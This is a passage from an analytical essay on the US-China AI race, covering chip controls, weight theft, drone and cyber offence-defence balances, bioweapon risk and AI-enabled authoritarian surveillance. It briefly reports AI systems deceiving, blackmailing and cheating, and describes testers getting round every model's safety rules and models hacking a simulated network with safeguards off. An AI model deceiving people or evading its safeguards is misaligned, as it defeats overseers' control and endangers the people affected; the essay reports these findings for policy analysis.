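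China could close the gap much faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Parrack warns that theft could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state's spies. A stolen model would be enough for a cyberattack, but China might not stay level for long, because it would not have the next model and would still need chips to run many copies.

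Chips reach China by purchase, smuggling and rental. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

China has gained more computing power by renting advanced chips than by smuggling them, because American law controlled the chips' sale but not their use over the internet. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. Enforcement can work, as it did when the United States threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia. The Malaysian government began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore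 fell by about 80%.

Anyone, including small countries and criminals, can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it afterwards. According to Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many come from Chinese companies, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, so fewer advanced abilities may spread this way.

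### Could a small lead grow?

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, works in the opposite direction. If AI does most of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts and work on them all at once.

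At that speed, a leading American company would do in a year the research that would take a Chinese company about 23 months. If nothing leaked, a seven-month lead would grow to about 18 months after one year and to three years after about 32 months. The Institute for Progress's estimate treats an advantage in chips as a fixed number of months, whereas Parrack's treats it as a difference in speed, so the lead keeps growing.

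A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. If AI made research five times as fast in both countries, America would still be seven months ahead, but that lead would equal 35 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly three years. This is the most plausible way for the measured gap to become the one in Amodei's comparison, and it depends on how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers say their models already speed up their research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this will speed up improvements in AI's abilities. A model can write code in minutes, but a training run can still take weeks.

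The measured gap has stayed near its average of seven months even as the leading companies have used AI more and more in their work, so it does not yet show a runaway lead. The effect of self-improvement may be too recent to show, or the leaks may be cancelling it out. Chinese companies use American models for their own research, so they share some of the benefit. An American company could stop that by keeping its best research model to itself, but the gap would then widen without outside testers being able to measure it.

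### From better models to better weapons

Anthropic claims in its paper that a government can field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for drones and vehicles, given the slow adoption that Scharre describes. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a higher test score does not produce AI-driven drones.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how well armed forces adopt new inventions depends on money and on what he calls organisational capital, meaning an institution's ability to change how it works. Inventions spread slowly if they are expensive and have no civilian use, or if they force officers to give up established roles.

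A country that invents a weapon can still fall behind in using it, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and British admirals expected battleships to decide a war at sea. By 1941 the Japanese and American navies were much better at using carriers as their main striking force.

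Frontier models cost a lot to train, but they have a huge civilian market and are cheap to copy or rent. On Horowitz's theory, armies should therefore have little trouble paying to use them but great difficulty reorganising to do so. A lead in models might disappear within months, but an army that learned to use them well could stay ahead for years.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve many industries at once. Ding argues that countries gain power from them more by spreading them widely than by inventing them first, and that spreading them takes large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools through far more of its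 industry and became the larger economic power.

Ding has argued that China is much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which is encouraging for the United States. Beijing is trying to change this. Chan told a congressional committee that China's national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that foreigners often mistake such plans for results.

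China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. By most estimates Chinese companies make at least 70% of the world's commercial drones, and DJI alone makes the majority. Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries are together more than twice the size of America's, and that China can build over 200 times as much shipping. If both countries had similar AI, China could put it into more machines, although the United States could run more copies of it.

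### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers to tighten controls on China. The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Washington can bargain with Beijing from a position of strength. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than America does, uses it for hacking and sells cheap AI systems around the world.

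Chips account for most of the difference between the two scenarios. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its restrictions. For the longer lead, the United States would have to stop China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and keep chipmaking tools out of the country. Anthropic also expects AI to help build its successors, so an advantage in chips would lead to better algorithms.

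By the formula above, 11 times the compute gives a lead of about 11 months, just short of the bottom of Anthropic's range. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months, which assumes no close following, is just inside it. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible if the controls work very well. A 24-month lead would require a chip advantage of about 170 to 1, or a large boost from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible", and it has a commercial interest in controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

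In the less favourable scenario, China gains a military advantage with slightly worse models because it puts them to use sooner, much as Horowitz and Ding would expect. This also limits Anthropic's own case for a lead in models. The longest lead Anthropic describes, two years, is shorter than the five to ten years that a Western weapons programme typically takes, though it could be decisive in cyberattacks. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

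## Do cheap AI weapons help attackers and small groups more than defenders?

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult atomic bombs were to make. He argued that despots tend to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or complicated, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions succeeded partly because gunsmiths could make muskets almost anywhere. Smuggled rifles later allowed Boers, Moroccans and Ethiopians to fight for their independence.

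Orwell wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only so long as nobody has an answer to it. He also didn't assume that the weak would use such a weapon well. He wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

By Orwell's test, training a frontier model is like building a battleship, because only a few companies can pay for the chips and data centres. Using one is more like owning a rifle, because running another copy of an existing model costs only the computing power. The owner of a closed model can still refuse a customer, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Terrorists, criminals and militias can therefore benefit from the race between America and China without winning it. How much they benefit depends largely on whether their targets have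 effective defences.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of a successful defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses it as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to get a given result. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need to spend $3 million, the balance is one third, which favours the defender.

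Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio can change when both sides do more of the same thing, whereas many earlier definitions treated it as fixed for a given technology. A wall along half a border, for example, is of little use because invaders can walk around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. AI works much like a bigger budget, since it lets both sides use more drones or search more software for flaws.

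They apply this idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defenders find *D*, and the defenders fix everything they find. Then

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The middle column of the table shows this formula's results for a program with 100 flaws. The last column shows the results for the same program if the defenders fix only 80% of the flaws they find.

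| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

Better search tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. As the tools improve further, they help the defenders, who miss fewer and fewer flaws. If both sides use similar AI models, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders further. But nobody knows how many flaws real software has, and programmers keep adding new ones, so it is hard to tell which half of the table matches the real world. The last column suggests that the speed of repairs may matter as much as the quality of the search.

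### Drones

In Orwell's terms, an "answer" to a drone is something that can shoot it down at an affordable price. A Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran and Russia use, costs very roughly $35,000. The prices below are approximate published figures from 2025 and 2026.

| Interceptor | Price | Compared with one Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | about 114 times as much |
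| Coyote, an American interceptor drone | $100,000 | about 3 times as much |
| Small Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | about one fourteenth |

The Ukrainian interceptors cost less than the drones they shoot down, although their price excludes radars, crews and interceptors that miss. A $4 million missile can also be good value if it saves a power station. The main problem with such missiles is that defenders run out of them.

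Cheap interceptors still leave a problem of scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for missile defence, in which *A* missiles face *D* interceptors and each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting. If every missile that survives hits its target, then

expected hits = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

With 100 attackers, 200 interceptors and a 70% chance of each interceptor hitting, nine attackers get through. With ten times as many on both sides, 90 get through, so damage rises when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might eventually be an exception, because defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate with one another and take on several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain.

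Small groups usually look for a gap in defences rather than send hundreds of drones. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and the United States blamed a militia backed by Iran. In August 2025 a drone brought down a Colombian police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers, in an attack the government attributed to former FARC guerrillas. A government that wants to prevent such attacks has to protect thousands of police posts, prisons and substations, because an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected.

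By Kempkey and colleagues' count, the Mexican cartels' attacks had already risen to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Ukrainian counter-intelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the growth in Mexico began before those reports. People can learn things in a war zone that they can't learn from a manual or chatbot, such as how to fly despite jamming and how to fit drones into a group's existing tactics. They have many places to learn, as Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946.

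Two rebellions show Orwell's rule and its limit. In late 2024, Syrian rebels used home-made attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in under two weeks. The drones were only one cause, since Assad's army was demoralised and his Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere. The group that led the offensive was on the United States' list of terrorist organisations at the time, so it is hard to say whether this was a victory for good actors. In Myanmar, resistance fighters used converted commercial drones to help capture many army posts in 2023. The military government then bought large numbers of Chinese drones and jammers, and by 2025 was retaking territory.

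Most of these drones had human pilots. AI could make them more useful to small groups by replacing some of the pilot's skill and by steering the drone after a jammer cuts its radio link. That would make jamming, one of the Myanmar army's countermeasures, less effective.

### Cyberattacks

AI is much further along in cyberattack, where it can do nearly all the work itself. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI spent five months building the network with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and chose not to plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model started on one computer without any login details and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password from the network's research section.

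Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Engadget also reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

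Several conditions helped the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off. A setup error let the models reach internal machines that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

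*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports separate tests that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

At $168 a run, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. Attacking 1,000 organisations would cost $168,000. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $16,800, which is far less than many ransoms.

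Criminals have so far relied on much simpler methods. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published advice after a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use free programs such as ARTEX, which direct a group of AI agents to probe a network. Companies normally use these programs to test their own defences. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers combine the programs with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

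According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agents mostly look for default or leaked passwords and badly configured services. The security company Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running such programs. The NCSC advises putting basic security first, for example by using strong authentication and closing off services that only staff or partners need to reach.

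So defenders had an answer, but many had not used it. Organisations could get away with weak passwords when attackers had to look for them by hand. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC believes an AI agent can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Some criminals have more victims than they can handle. When one American company contacted its hackers to give in to their demands, the hackers replied that they were too busy, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Attackers' working hours now seem to limit how much money they can collect, and AI could reduce the work of dealing with victims too.

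### Giving defenders a head start

If good actors benefit from getting a technology first, giving them a new model before anyone else should make attacks harder. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier, easier AISI network. It offered the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About a dozen large organisations took part at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and more than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

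According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it limited to vetted experts. However, security specialist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat, The Record reported. Mythos also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though AISI noted that it got stuck in the office computers and never reached the machinery.

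A head start lasts until attackers can get an equally good model that nobody supervises. In AISI's cyberattack tests, leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The open models are much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the same delay applied to Mythos, the defenders' head start would have ended between August and November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, it would end between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurement does not show whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. But Haigh expects them to match the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

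It is hard to tell how well Glasswing worked. The autumn attacks used no new flaws, perhaps because defenders had fixed the worst ones, but criminals with a list of default passwords had little need for new flaws anyway. The attacks do show that even the best model does little for an organisation that won't act on what it finds. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of customers, but each customer has to change its own default password.

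Finding a flaw early is still valuable when it affects everyone. In November, governments and companies hurried to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to the Associated Press story *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* in Boston 25 News. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours. But hurried updates can break things, and TechRadar suggests they caused some of November's large technology outages.

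### Biological weapons

A pathogen that spreads between people makes its own copies, so a small group would not need a large factory to do enormous harm. Lack of skill has been the main obstacle. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have died. Two years later the sect killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, which does not spread from one victim to the next.

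AI may supply some of the missing skill. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary of AISI's work, reported that models had beaten researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and had helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. To make a weapon, a group would still need suitable materials and would have to carry out many further steps in secret.

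Kempkey and colleagues break the risk of catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity

Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably increase the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because physical obstacles remain. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success but left severity unchanged, the expected harm would be four times as great. The doubling is hypothetical, since they judge only the direction of each change. They are especially uncertain about biological attacks.

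Developers can try to stop their models from helping attackers. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, but they got round the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers of open models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for models of proteins, but that someone who downloaded such a model might be able to undo it with further training.

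Defences against an epidemic are slow compared with its spread. The G7 countries adopted a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days in a future pandemic. If 100 people were infected at the start and the number doubled every week, about two million would be infected by then. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna designed a Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, but trials and production took most of the rest of the year. AI can most easily speed up design, which was already fast. Air filters, masks, wastewater testing and screening of synthetic DNA orders might help more in the first weeks, and a country does not need to lead in AI to have them.

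Defensive research can also be misused. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

### Can good AI police bad AI?

LeCun responded to fears of misuse by arguing that good people's AI would defeat bad people's AI. The balance of resources supports his argument, since technology companies and governments have far more computing power than any criminal gang. Futurescot reports that Britain's NCSC is launching a "Cyber Shield", which will use frontier AI to find and respond to threats across the country. This could help hospitals and small firms that cannot afford a security team.

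But a defender cannot use AI as freely as an attacker can, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains. It quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive ones political. An attacker can let an agent try anything, because the attacker loses little if it crashes a server. A defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server might close a hospital ward, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do and persuade the people who run the server to agree. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against AI attacks, but says this will take time. Meanwhile it recommends measures such as planting fake passwords, which give early warning of an intruding agent and waste its time.

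LeCun's reply is therefore strongest for software, where defenders can fix a flaw and copy the fix everywhere. It is weaker for drones, because every site needs its own protection, and weakest for a new disease, because AI cannot yet shorten every stage of making and distributing a vaccine.

LeCun's case for open release also conflicts with the idea of a head start. Glasswing gave good actors an advantage because Anthropic kept Mythos from everyone else. If Anthropic had released it openly, a small charity could have used it to check its own software for flaws, but a gang attacking the charity could have used it to look for the same flaws on the same day. Keeping models closed for longer gives defenders more time, but it lets a few companies choose who counts as a defender, and LeCun regards that concentration of power as the greater danger.

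A national lead in AI protects people from small groups only if those groups get similar models after a delay and defenders use that time to prepare. Faster progress at the frontier does not by itself lengthen the delay. If open models stay four to seven months behind while the best models improve twice as fast, defenders will have the same few months to prepare for a much larger jump in what attackers can do.

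## Do AI weapons serve dictatorships better than democracies?

Orwell judged weapons by their cost, but rulers also have to consider how many people must agree to use them. Rifles are cheap, but a government that relies on them to stay in power needs thousands of people who will fire at their neighbours. AI could reduce that number, which is the main reason for thinking that it favours dictators, whoever develops it first. In an essay for the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy group, Hannah Delaney argues that AI suits autocracies because it takes human choice out of some tasks and helps a government centralise control. The race argument's fourth premise, that authoritarian states would do far more harm with AI, rests largely on this claim.

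### Soldiers and police who can refuse

In March 1917 Tsar Nicholas II ordered the Petrograd garrison to end the strikes and bread protests in the Russian capital. On 11 March soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again, shot their captain and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of troops had changed sides, and three days later Nicholas abdicated.

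In 1989, China's leaders ordered the army to clear protesters from central Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops in, and a court martial sent him to prison. His refusal made little difference because enough other officers obeyed. The leadership replaced him and brought in units from other parts of the country, and on the night of 3 June troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

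Dictators are in more danger from their own colleagues than from popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. A coup needs armed men who will join it or at least stand aside, so a dictator has to keep officers, guards and police content with pay, promotions and privileges.

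Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, explains how machines could end this dependence in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She starts from the theory that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the group whose support they need. A ruler who could cheaply watch and frighten those supporters would have less need to reward them. Roff imagines autonomous weapons linked to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity. Such a system could track down and attack an opponent without involving a police officer who might take a bribe, feel pity or change sides.

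Roff accepts that rulers would still need officials, and that people might eventually rise up against a government that relied on terror. But she thinks that automated violence could keep some regimes in power, especially those with income from natural resources or foreign aid, and that other regimes would copy them.

This is still a prediction. As far as outsiders can tell, no government has put down a mass protest with autonomous weapons. Engineers would have to build, program and repair the machines, and they could refuse too. The machines might also misbehave. Amodei notes that developers have already seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and cheat, so no ruler can yet count on autonomous weapons to obey every order.

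A ruler could get part of the benefit with much simpler technology. A reader who commented on Roff's article suggested remotely operated riot-control robots. The operators would be fewer than the police they replaced, software would record everything they did, and a few armed loyalists could supervise a whole room of them. Unlike the mutineers in Petrograd, who had rifles and could walk to the next barracks, the operators would have no weapons within reach and might not know where their colleagues were.

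### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already strengthens a dictatorship comes from surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

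When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

Measuring the effect on protest was harder. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police force controls. They combined records of rain, thunder, visibility and other conditions with news of unrest elsewhere in China to predict when each district was likely to see protests. Then they compared how often that weather led to actual unrest in districts with more and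 less facial recognition. If *S* is the amount the local police had already bought, and everything is in standard deviations from the average, then

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*

The effect is 0.92 in a district with an average amount of facial recognition and 0.69, a quarter less, in a district one standard deviation above average. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not produce this reduction, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

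The estimated reduction of a quarter has a wide margin of error, from almost nothing to about a half. When the weather was average, extra facial recognition hardly changed the amount of unrest, so it seems to have prevented flare-ups without ending the discontent behind them. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found a small-scale example of what Roff predicted. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The government still needed people to make arrests, but it needed fewer officers on the street.

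The contracts also helped the companies. After its first contract with a security agency in a district that had recently seen unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and can also give a company access to huge collections of faces and video for training its software. In this industry, government spending on repression funded new software that made repression easier. This runs against the argument, often made by economists, that dictatorships discourage invention because a ruler can seize whatever an inventor earns.

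That is evidence against the hope that China's political system alone will hold back its AI. But the study covers only one kind of software and ends in 2020, before chatbots became a large business, and nobody has shown the same cycle for weapons.

### Who buys surveillance AI

A company's chance of starting to export tripled after it won one of these politically motivated contracts. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. Huawei, for example, sold Laos a "Safe City" system in 2015. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest at home. It did not find this pattern in purchases of AI from the United States.

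Strong democracies use AI surveillance too. Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment found it in at least 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. The systems were in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, probably because democracies tend to be richer. The survey counted countries that had the technology, whether they used it to look for stolen cars or for dissidents.

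An American lead in frontier models would do little to limit these exports. Facial recognition does not need the newest chips or the largest models, and dozens of governments already have it. A lead might matter more for the robot police that Roff describes, if they need much better AI. The ruler of a small dictatorship who imported them would have less reason to fear his own guards, but he would depend on a foreign supplier, such as China, that could stop sending updates or might have built in a secret way to switch the robots off.

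### Why dictators weaken their own armies

Fear of a coup also affects how dictatorships fight other countries. An army that is good at capturing cities can also capture the presidential palace, so many dictators deliberately weaken their own forces, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how this affects promotions, training, command and information sharing. The last column of the table covers how far obedient machines could help.

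| What the ruler does | What it costs in battle | Could machines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes loyal officers over able ones | Bad decisions | Partly, if AI plans operations and officers follow the plans |
| Limits large, realistic exercises | Units cannot fight together | Yes, for the machines, since every copy has the same skills |
| Makes officers ask the capital for permission | Slow reactions | Only if the ruler lets the machines act alone |
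| Stops units from talking to one another | Poor coordination | Only if the ruler lets the machines share data |

Saddam Hussein did all four in the early years of Iraq's war with Iran, and his army performed badly despite its modern equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he began to fear defeat more than a coup. He gave his best units abler officers, realistic training and more freedom to act, and in April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days. Nerve gas and much larger numbers also helped, but the army already had chemical weapons and plenty of tanks before the reforms.

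Not all dictatorships coup-proof their armies. North Vietnam's leaders had little reason to fear their officers, so they could train them for war. Talmadge contrasts their army with that of South Vietnam, whose rulers constantly feared coups. China is difficult to classify. The Communist Party has controlled its army for almost a century, yet in October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official reason was corruption. Outsiders cannot tell whether the purge will improve the quality of China's generals or only make them more afraid.

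Machines that obeyed only the ruler would make these precautions unnecessary, because drones have no political ambitions. Biddle thinks armies benefit when sergeants act on their own initiative, and such weapons could provide some of that benefit without the ruler having to trust any sergeants.

But someone has to hold the codes that control an autonomous army, and that person could use them in a coup. An officer who plans a coup today must win over other officers and hope that their soldiers follow, whereas one who could take control of such an army might need only a few engineers. A careful dictator would divide the machines among rival agencies and stop any one agency from commanding the rest, which would bring back the poor coordination that the machines were supposed to fix. No dictatorship has an army like this, so both the better coordination and the coup risk are guesses.

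### How often democracies win

If dictatorships fight badly, democracies should win more often. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam tested this in *Democracies at War* (2002), using wars between states from 1816 to 1987 and leaving out draws.

| Type of government | Wins when it started the war | Wins when another state attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

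Overall, democracies won about 76% of their wars. Reiter and Stam give two main reasons. Elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they tend to start only wars they will probably win. Soldiers from democracies also showed more initiative and had better leaders in battle, though the democratic advantage shrank in long wars. Reiter and Stam found little support for the idea that democracies win because they are richer or help one another more.

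Michael Desch replied the same year that the type of government hardly matters. He argued that many of the wars were not fair tests, because the democracy was much stronger than its opponent or fought beside a dictatorship. The Second World War counts as a victory for the United States and Britain, but most of the German soldiers who died in it were fighting the Soviet Union.

Alexander Downes (2009) reworked the statistics by putting the draws back in and separating the states that started a war from those that joined it later. Democracies were then not significantly more likely to win. Downes also examined President Johnson's decision to send large forces to Vietnam in 1965, a case in which domestic politics pushed an elected leader into a bad war rather than keeping him out of one. Johnson doubted that the United States could win, but he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his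 programme at home.

The record therefore suggests that democracies have a modest advantage at best, and how AI would affect it depends on why they have it. If democracies win because their soldiers are better, autonomous weapons could narrow the gap. A rich dictatorship with badly trained troops would gain the most, since it could buy machines instead of spending decades improving its schools and training sergeants. If democracies win because their leaders choose wars carefully, the prospect of few casualties could make those leaders less careful. And if Desch is right that a country's power matters more than its political system, the effect of AI will depend mainly on who can build more of it.

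### What frightened people do not tell a dictator

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) make a serious argument in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI will weaken dictatorships. Every government needs to find out whether its policies work. Voters, journalists and opposition parties tell elected leaders when something has gone wrong, but in a dictatorship people keep quiet and officials report success. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting new diseases, but local officials did not use it when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

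An AI system that learns from such reports will repeat what is false in them. If the police train software on arrest records to find future dissidents, it will pick out the kinds of people they already arrest, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that it works. Farrell and colleagues say this happens in democracies too, but people there can protest or go to court. Under a dictatorship, the officials who could correct the software often have the same biases as the software. More data does not solve the problem. Siddarth reports that Scharre thinks the quality of data matters more than the quantity.

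Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how the political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument. He used ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive writing to examine whether machine learning lets a government silence people and still learn what they think. He found that it did not, because when people censor themselves, their posts reveal less about their real opinions, and software trained on those posts gets worse at recognising dissent. The software did worst in a crisis, when people suddenly began to say what they meant.

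Even accurate software forces a government to choose between flagging innocent people and missing real threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how any system that predicts threats needs a cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million are planning a revolt. A sensitive setting might catch 90% of the plotters but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, giving the police a list of 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.1% might catch half of the plotters. The list would then have 500 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, and the other 500 plotters would remain free. The article describes China as swinging between too many false alarms, which turn loyal citizens into enemies, and too few alarms, which leave real enemies alone.

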